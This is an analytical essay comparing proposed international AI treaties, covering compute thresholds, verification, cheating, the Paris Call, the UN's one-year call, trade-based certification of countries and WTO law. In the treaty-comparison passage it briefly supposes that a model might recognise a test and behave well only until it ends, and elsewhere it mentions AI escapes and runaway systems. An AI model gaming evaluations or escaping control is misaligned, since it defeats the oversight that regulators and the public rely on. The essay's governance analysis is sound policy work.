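Most treaty proposals limit training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and using large amounts of it requires thousands of chips, which inspectors can count. The best-known proposals differ mainly in where they set the limit and who may exceed it.

The conditional AI safety treaty by Scholefield and colleagues would let companies train models above the threshold under supervision. National AI safety institutes would set the threshold and examine models during training, with access to their inner workings. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, the government would have to make the developer pause. Private auditors would check the developer's security and management. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and the United States and China would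 both have to join.

Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, wants states to prohibit superintelligence. In 2023 Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence, whose members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to revise the threshold. Their related proposal would reserve the largest training runs for a multinational consortium. Scholefield and colleagues compare these plans with others by Tolga Bilge, the campaign group PauseAI and a team led by Duncan Cass-Beggs.

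| Proposal | Oversight begins at | Limit on the largest models |
|---|---|---|
| Scholefield and colleagues | A level set by safety institutes | Pause if an institute finds an unacceptable risk |
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ operations | Only a multinational consortium may train above 10²⁴ |
| Bilge | 10²³ operations | Only a joint laboratory may train above 10²³, and nobody above 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| PauseAI | 10²⁵ operations | Safety evaluations decide whether development may continue |
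| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | A "tolerable" level of risk | Only a joint laboratory may exceed it, and nobody may exceed an "unacceptable" level |

Miotti and Wasil's plan would have brought even OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, under oversight, since it took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train. Outside estimates for GPT-4, from 2023, are around 2 × 10²⁵, which is 20 times the level at which only their consortium could train models.

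The treaties also differ in who has to prove what. Miotti and Wasil want developers to show that a system is safe, as builders of nuclear plants must, but admit that nobody can yet explain how a model reaches its conclusions. Their rule would therefore stop most frontier training outside the consortium. Scholefield and colleagues would let institutes ask for similar proof, but their treaty requires a pause only when an institute finds an unacceptable risk. This is easier for the United States and China to accept, but it relies on tests that can miss a lot. The British institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A model that recognises a test might also behave well until the test is over.

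Scholefield and colleagues reject any exemption for a joint laboratory. Such a laboratory would give scientists from many countries a share in the work, but an accident there would be just as dangerous as one at a company.

### Verification, cheating and lost benefits

A treaty does little good if members cannot tell whether the others obey it. Scholefield and colleagues consider customs and financial records the easiest way to check, because they show where chips go. Satellite and infrared images, which can reveal large data centres, are the next easiest, followed by on-site inspections. The hardest method is building monitoring into the chips, which needs more research and might require governments to replace or modify chips already in use.

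None of these methods can detect the better algorithms that researchers devise. If developers learned each year to train an equally good model with a third of the compute, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need only 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years and would fall below a fixed threshold of 10²⁵. Two researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues therefore suggest revising thresholds as often as every couple of months, though few treaty bodies have worked that fast.

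Inspectors would also see commercial and military secrets. METR saw extensive private evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed from the published version most of what METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. AI companies in San Francisco would probably not be more open with a Chinese inspector. Nuclear inspectors handle the same problem by keeping what they see confidential. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and governments could rely on such conclusions if they trusted the inspectors.

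Some states might still cheat on an AI treaty. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme. That convention had no inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a surprise inspection of another, but no member did so in its first 25 years, partly because such a demand is an open accusation. Supporters of an AI treaty can answer that it need not catch every violation. Frontier training takes a great deal of power and equipment, so a small secret project would probably lag behind. A state that cheated would also endanger itself, because an AI system that nobody controls is useless as a weapon. But this danger would not deter a government that trusts its own engineers to keep control, and such a government would think the advantage worth cheating for.

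The last objection is that a limit would delay new medicines, scientific discoveries and economic growth. Suppose a one-year pause costs the world 2% of a year's income, and a catastrophe would cost 30 years' income (invented figures again). The pause is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.07 percentage points. People who think the risk is real will consider that a low threshold, and existing models would stay in use during the pause. It is harder to tell whether a pause would lower the risk at all. It might raise the risk if a less careful country or company used the time to take the lead. This is why Scholefield and colleagues insist on including both the United States and China, and why Christiano wants better security first.

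Poorer countries would have a further complaint, since they would share the losses from delay without having caused the danger. Several proposals offer them access to AI technology in return for joining. Others would apply trade pressure by restricting AI products from countries that an international body had not certified.

### The Paris Call and the UN's one-year call

Governments have so far agreed to much less than any of these treaties. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

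Like the conditional treaty, the Paris Call provides for testing, but it has no compute threshold, common risk limit or deadline, and it gives nobody the power to order a pause. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The alerts may be its most useful part, because a country that learned of an escape within hours could isolate its networks. Scholefield and colleagues also argue that records of real harm could build support for stricter rules, since people often act only after something has gone wrong.

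On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Every UN member could take part, including those with no AI industry. The call does not specify what the framework would forbid. It could become a framework convention, in which countries first agree on general aims and add detailed protocols later, as they did on climate change. Such a convention is easier to sign than a ban, but countries might agree only on the general aims within a year. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to keep pressing countries to agree.

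A year is very short for a treaty with inspections. Negotiators spent more than a decade on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, over four years after countries began signing it. PauseAI would start with the United States and China, followed by the EU. Two governments can agree faster than 193, and these two could together regulate most of the leading AI companies.

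## A proposal to bar goods made with AI from uncertified countries

An AI treaty between the United States and China would still need a way to bring in other countries and make members follow its rules. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes to do both through trade. Countries that regulated AI properly could sell AI products to one another, and the rest would lose those markets.

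### How certification would work

Under the plan, an International AI Organisation would set minimum standards for regulating frontier models and certify countries instead of companies. To be certified, a country would need laws that met the standards and a regulator able to enforce them. That regulator would inspect the country's AI companies itself, so foreign officials would learn few technical secrets. A government that could not afford such a regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies.

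Trager and colleagues suggest that the standards might require countries to license any training run above about 10²⁴ operations, which would cover GPT-4. Countries would also license the companies that do such training and data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. Those data centres would have to turn away unlicensed customers.

Members would then ban imports of products whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries. The ban could affect products from certified countries too. If Argentina had no certificate, Brazil would have to refuse a Japanese robot that ran on an Argentine model.

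Members could also stop exporting AI chips to uncertified countries. The United States already limits sales of advanced chips to China and some other countries, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an assessment that these controls have been "mostly successful". But some chips still reach forbidden buyers through third countries, and the controls will weaken if more countries learn to make advanced chips. Certification might reduce the number of chips that get through, because a member that allowed it would risk losing its own certificate.

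The last step is optional. A country would have to impose the import and export bans itself in order to get a certificate.

### Why members would enforce the bans

Punishing a country is expensive for the countries that do it, because their importers lose a supplier. Each government would rather let others do the punishing and still benefit from it, which economists call free-riding.

Suppose a member earns 30 a year from trading AI products with other members, and barring an uncertified neighbour's products costs it 2 (invented figures). If enforcement is voluntary, the member saves 2 by doing nothing, and if every member does the same, the neighbour goes unpunished. But if a member that does nothing loses its certificate, it risks 30 to save 2. Trager and colleagues point out that this reverses the usual problem, because members would enforce the bans by default and would have to organise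 to stop.

However, the organisation's board would still have to take the certificate away, and it might hesitate to do this to a powerful member. Part of the free-rider problem would therefore move from border enforcement to the board's decisions.

The incentive also fails if the uncertified country is large enough. Suppose barring American products cost a member 40, while its trade with the remaining members was worth only 15. That member would do better to leave, which would make membership less valuable for everyone else. Trager and colleagues accept that a few important markets could set off a chain of departures in this way. They also expect the stricter version to need more political will at the start.

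### Aviation, shipping and money laundering

Other industries already have systems like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results. It cannot ground planes, but the American aviation regulator can bar airlines from a country that does not meet ICAO standards. China and the EU have related rules. In shipping, another UN agency audits states, and ports can detain or refuse ships from those that fail. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up to fight money laundering, publishes lists of countries with weak controls.

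Trager and colleagues cite encouraging figures from civil aviation, where accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 even though the number of passengers grew many thousandfold. They also cite efforts against money laundering, where the share of countries complying with the FATF's 40 recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022.

Neither figure shows how much the certification system achieved. Aircraft became far more reliable over those 75 years, partly for reasons unrelated to ICAO. Trager and colleagues warn that trends in money laundering, and therefore the FATF's effectiveness, are inherently hard to assess. A country can adopt every law the FATF recommends without reducing money laundering.

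AI regulation may have more in common with rules against money laundering than with aviation safety rules. Everyone notices a plane crash, but if a regulator lets a company skip an AI safety test, it may be years before anyone finds out. An AI organisation could report rising compliance without knowing whether AI had become any safer.

Trager and colleagues note that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council have similar interests in aviation but partly different ones in AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) looked for national bans that could form the basis of an international agreement and found few on the most severe risks. Countries were least likely to detect a breach where they had adopted absolute bans.

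In 1944, 52 governments took about a month to negotiate the treaty that created ICAO. Trager and colleagues hoped governments could agree on the structure of an AI organisation within six months of a summit. More than three years after they published the plan, no international body certifies countries' AI regulation. China is promoting a World AI Cooperation Organization. According to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), earlier Chinese proposals stressed openness and respect for sovereignty, while some Western-led bodies are clubs of countries with shared values. An organisation built on respect for sovereignty seems unlikely to bar a member's products because of that member's AI laws.

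### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a more encouraging precedent because it used trade limits against a danger to the whole world. It phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans. UNEP's *Article 4* required members to stop importing the main CFCs from non-members in 1990 and to stop exporting to them in 1993. Members also had to ban imports from non-members of listed products that contained the chemicals, unless they had objected to the list. A non-member was exempt from these limits if the members agreed that it was obeying the rules.

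By 1997, 163 countries had ratified the Protocol, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). The policy researcher Duncan Brack concludes that the trade provisions contributed significantly to attracting them. The negotiators later disagreed about whether the provisions were mainly meant to attract as many members as possible or to stop CFC production from moving to countries outside the treaty. An AI agreement would also face the problem of relocation, since developers can train models wherever the rules are lightest.

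But besides limiting trade, the Protocol gave developing countries money, technical help and ten extra years to comply. Companies also found substitutes. In 1986 DuPont, the largest American producer of CFCs, said it could have alternatives on the market within about five years, and many industries later gave up CFCs faster or more cheaply than they had predicted. Most countries therefore lost little by joining. A country that gave up training frontier models could not replace them so easily.

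### Climate clubs

In *Climate Clubs*, the economist William Nordhaus (2015) calculates how much difference a trade penalty can make, starting with countries that act alone. Suppose one more tonne of carbon dioxide does $50 of damage worldwide. A country with 5% of the world economy suffers about $2.50 of that damage, so a carbon price above $2.50 is not in its own interest. In general, each country chooses a price equal to its share of the world economy times the worldwide damage per tonne.

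Nordhaus calculates the world average by weighting each country's price by its size, which amounts to adding up the squares of the countries' shares. With ten equal countries, the sum is 10 × 0.1², or 0.1, so the average price is a tenth of what it should be. With countries' actual sizes, it is about 12%.

Voluntary agreements improve on this only slightly. As more countries join, the agreed price rises further above what each would choose alone, and leaving becomes more tempting. In Nordhaus's example of ten identical countries, only agreements between two countries are stable, and the average price reaches a fifth of the right level.

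Nordhaus therefore proposes that members charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. His calculations suggest that a fairly low tariff would persuade most countries to join if the agreed carbon price were no more than about $50 a tonne. A trade penalty works while a country loses less by joining than by staying out. A government that expects frontier AI to transform its economy or its army would give up far more by joining an AI agreement than by paying a modest carbon price, so a similar tariff may not persuade it.

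### Which treaties work

The best evidence on treaties in general is mixed. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 224 studies and combined the results of the 82 better ones. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently did what governments had intended. The review also compared the effects of complaints procedures, enforcement, oversight and transparency in treaties. Only enforcement was associated with better results, according to Global Strategy Lab's *GSL publishes groundbreaking global legal epidemiological research*.

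Trager and colleagues cite this study in support of their plan, and its result on enforcement does support it. Its result on trade is less relevant, because it shows that trade treaties tend to increase trade, not that a trade penalty makes a safety treaty work. Governments may also accept enforcement mainly in treaties they already intend to obey, in which case the apparent effect of enforcement would be due to their intentions. Still, the study is a reason to doubt AI treaties that rely on inspections and goodwill alone.

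### What customs officers would have to know

Enforcing the import ban requires knowing which AI went into a product. Trager and colleagues describe the ban's scope in several ways, from "relevant AI products" to any product whose development involved AI. The difference matters a great deal because programmers almost everywhere now use AI to write code.

| What the ban covers | Example | What the importer would have to show |
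|---|---|---|
| AI models and products that contain them | A self-driving car | Where the developer trained the model |
| Products with code that AI wrote | A washing machine | Which AI tools each programmer used |
| Products that a company designed or made with AI's help | A chair | Which AI tools every firm in the supply chain used |

The first row is difficult but possible. The American rule on connected cars similarly makes carmakers trace their software and answer for mistakes. In the other two rows, even a long inspection of the product could fail to show which AI was used. Code from a Chinese model can look just like code from an American one, and a programmer in Germany can run an open-weight model on a laptop without telling anyone.

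Suppliers' declarations would contain many errors. If a car had software from 100 suppliers and each declaration had an independent 99% chance of being right, all 100 would be right for only about 37% of cars. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists tracing components through AI supply chains as an unsolved problem.

The members of the Montreal Protocol faced the same question in the 1990s. Manufacturers used CFCs to clean circuit boards, but the finished boards did not necessarily contain any. The treaty required members to consider banning products made with the chemicals but not containing them. In 1993 they decided that this was "not feasible" at that stage, according to UNEP's *Decision V/17*. The treaty succeeded without such a ban because controlling the chemicals themselves was enough. An AI agreement could likewise cover models and products that contain them, but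 not those that AI only helped to make.

Nordhaus's uniform tariff would avoid the tracing problem. Customs officers would only need to know which country a shipment came from, which they already check. But the tariff would punish a shirt factory for its government's AI policy, and that would be much harder to defend under trade law.

### Armies and countries that prefer AI to trade

The plan leaves out AI that governments build for their armed forces and intelligence services. Trager and colleagues left it out because they expected arms control to be slow, and because American companies were investing far more in AI than the American government was (about $47 billion compared with about $3 billion in 2022). They also thought that rules for civilian AI would influence military AI, since armies buy much of their technology from the same suppliers.

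The exemption is still a serious gap, because a government could move a dangerous project into its defence ministry and keep its certificate. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) names countries that never join and secret state projects inside member countries as the two main threats to its own treaty. The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose would ideally also cover military models. Limits on chip exports would help somewhat, because armies also need chips to train models, but the limits apply only to countries without certificates.

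A country might also choose unrestricted AI over access to foreign markets. United States exports equal only about a tenth of its national income, and most have nothing to do with AI. If the US government believed that American companies were close to superintelligence, losing some exports would hardly stop it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers it uncertain whether countries with and without advanced AI would keep gaining from trade with each other. If the country furthest ahead no longer gained from such trade, the threat of exclusion would be weakest against the country that others would most need to restrain.

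Scholefield and colleagues expect the incentive to be powerful if the United States and China both adopt the plan, and that seems right for nearly every other country. If either stayed out, members would have to ban many of the best models and a vast range of products. If each led its own club, countries in between would have to choose one or meet two sets of rules. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, expects governments to form clubs of like-minded countries to avoid conflicting rules and a race to the lightest ones, but thinks their rivalry will push them towards isolation. A small club is easier to start, but Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, warn that it may find it harder to recruit the countries it left out.

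### Harms that do not arrive in goods

An import ban could keep out a car with unsafe software, and it could penalise a developer that trained a model on pirated books. Even a perfect ban would not stop a hacker, a virus or a runaway AI system, because these can cause harm in a country without passing through customs.

The plan can reduce these harms only by giving the country where they originate a reason to regulate better. That could work for a laboratory that needs foreign customers or chips, but the plan could do little about a man in Addis Ababa who already has an open-weight model, whether or not Ethiopia is certified. The plan is not meant to prevent job losses in places such as Manila, since a certified country may automate as much work as it likes.

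Certification might still lower the risk of a catastrophe considerably, because most frontier developers sell abroad. But a member would have to rely on other governments to supervise their developers, and its own customs officers would contribute only the threat of blocking imports.

### What trade law allows

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid countries from banning imports or treating one member's products worse than another's. Trager and colleagues think it debatable whether these rules apply to AI, but they assume so and argue that the bans could fit within the rules' exceptions.

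A government may restrict trade when necessary to protect public morals or people's lives and health, but it may not use these exceptions to discriminate arbitrarily or disguise protectionism. A separate exception covers action that a country "considers necessary" for its essential security. In 2019 a WTO panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia held that judges may check whether a real emergency exists, even though that wording seems to let each government judge for itself. The United States rejects such review.

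To decide whether a measure is necessary, WTO judges weigh four things.

| What the judges weigh | How the import ban would do |
|---|---|
| The importance of the aim | Well, if the aim is to prevent deaths |
| How much the measure contributes to it | Well for dangerous models, badly for chairs and washing machines |
| How much it restricts trade | Badly, if it covers everything AI helped to make |
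| Whether a less restrictive measure is reasonably available | Uncertain, because members could certify companies instead |

Trager and colleagues expect the ban to pass legal review if it is effective, since saving lives can justify a severe restriction. The difficulty of tracing which goods were made with AI is therefore also a legal problem, because a ban that customs officers cannot apply contributes little to safety.

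In *US–Gambling*, Antigua and Barbuda challenged at the WTO American laws against online betting. In 2005 the WTO's appeal judges accepted that the laws were necessary to protect public morals and public order. The United States still lost part of the case because it had not shown that it applied the same ban to American companies taking bets on horse races. A country that barred foreign AI for safety reasons would likewise have to be as strict with its own developers.

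The case also shows that a country can win at the WTO and gain little. The United States did not open its market, and in 2007 an arbitrator allowed Antigua to retaliate by suspending American intellectual property rights worth up to $21 million a year. Antigua has never done so. The WTO's appeals body has not functioned since December 2019 because the United States has blocked the appointment of new judges, so a government that loses a case can often file an appeal that cannot be heard.

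### Shrimps, turtles and process-based import rules

A ban on products made with uncertified AI is a process-based import rule, meaning that it restricts products for how they are made, even if the products themselves are harmless. Trade lawyers have argued about such rules since the early 1990s, when two dispute panels rejected an American ban on tuna caught in ways that killed dolphins. Opponents fear that rich countries will use access to their markets to dictate how other countries produce goods. Supporters reply that without such rules, a country must accept imports whose production causes the damage it is trying to prevent.

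The most useful ruling for an AI ban is *Shrimp–Turtle*. American law barred shrimp from countries that did not make their trawlers protect sea turtles, for instance by fitting nets with an escape hatch. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. In 1998 the appeal judges held that an exception for conserving natural resources could cover such a law, even though the fishing took place abroad. The turtles also migrated through American waters, which gave the United States a sufficient connection to them. A country that banned AI goods would have a similar connection to a danger that could cross its borders, but a weaker one to harms that affected only people abroad.

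The United States lost the first case because of how it applied the law. It had negotiated seriously with some countries but not with the four that complained, and it had expected all of them to copy the American programme. It had also certified countries rather than boats, so it turned away shrimp from trawlers that used the right nets but fished in an uncertified country's waters. The United States then offered negotiations, accepted other equally effective methods, and let in shipments from individual boats that protected turtles. In 2001 the judges approved the revised system.

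One problem with Trager and colleagues' plan is that it would shut out even a careful company because of its government. Exempting such companies would make the ban easier to defend, but it would weaken the pressure on the government, because the country's best exporters could get into the market without any change in its laws. The Montreal Protocol's exemption was better for putting pressure on governments because it applied to whole countries that obeyed the rules.

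The new organisation could also help by setting international standards, because WTO rules on technical requirements favour measures that follow them. However, in a 2012 case about tuna labels, the appeal judges held that a standard-setting body counts as international only if all WTO members can join. A club that admitted only friendly governments would lose this advantage.

### American threats of retaliation

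Members would also have to withstand retaliation, whatever the law allows. In February 2025 President Donald Trump ordered his administration to consider tariffs in response to foreign taxes, fines and rules that burdened American technology companies. In June Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax within days. In August Trump threatened countries with such taxes or rules with extra tariffs and limits on exports of American chips. Trager and colleagues had seen chips as a tool for the organisation's members, but the United States could limit chip exports to those members in retaliation.

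The EU gave in less. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. Less than two weeks later, the American trade office named European companies, including SAP, Spotify and Mistral, that might face fees or restrictions in the United States if the EU did not change course. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down many of Trump's tariffs. The trade representative, Jamieson Greer, then announced investigations that could lead to new tariffs, and said they would probably cover discrimination against American technology companies.

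The United States made these threats in response to taxes and fines that cost American companies a small part of their revenue. A ban on those companies' products would probably provoke a stronger reaction. Canada sells most of its exports to the United States and could hardly risk that reaction alone. A large group of countries could, especially if all of them had to impose the ban at once, because the United States could not punish them all without badly damaging its own economy.

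### The charge of protectionism

American complaints about foreign AI rules began before Trump returned to office. Aaronson (2024), in *The Age of AI Nationalism and Its Effects*, notes that the American trade office mentioned AI legislation as a possible trade barrier in 2023. A year later, the office criticised drafts of the EU's AI Act for doing too little to protect source code that companies had to show to regulators.

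Aaronson's criticism is broader and also applies to the United States. Governments restrict foreign access to chips, subsidies and data, sometimes without meaning to discriminate, which makes it harder for other countries to develop AI that suits their needs. In *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, Aaronson (2025) finds that such policies appear to help the countries with the largest and most established technology firms. A certification system could also help those countries if they wrote the standards. Trager and colleagues suggest that the most advanced AI countries might get reserved seats on the board, as the leading nuclear countries do at the International Atomic Energy Agency. Those countries may refuse to join without reserved seats, but a poorer country might see an organisation that grants them as a cartel.

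Supporters of the plan can reply that it leaves less room for protectionism than current practice. An international body, rather than the importing country, would decide whether a rival's products were unsafe, and its decision would apply to every member's market. A government that wanted to shelter its own firms would have to persuade the whole board. Free monitoring would help poorer countries qualify, and so could extra time and money, which worked in the ozone treaty.

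This reply is strongest for a narrow ban that covers only powerful models and products that contain them. Importers could comply with it, and judges would find it easier to accept. But a narrow ban would threaten less of an uncertified country's trade, so its government would have less reason to join.
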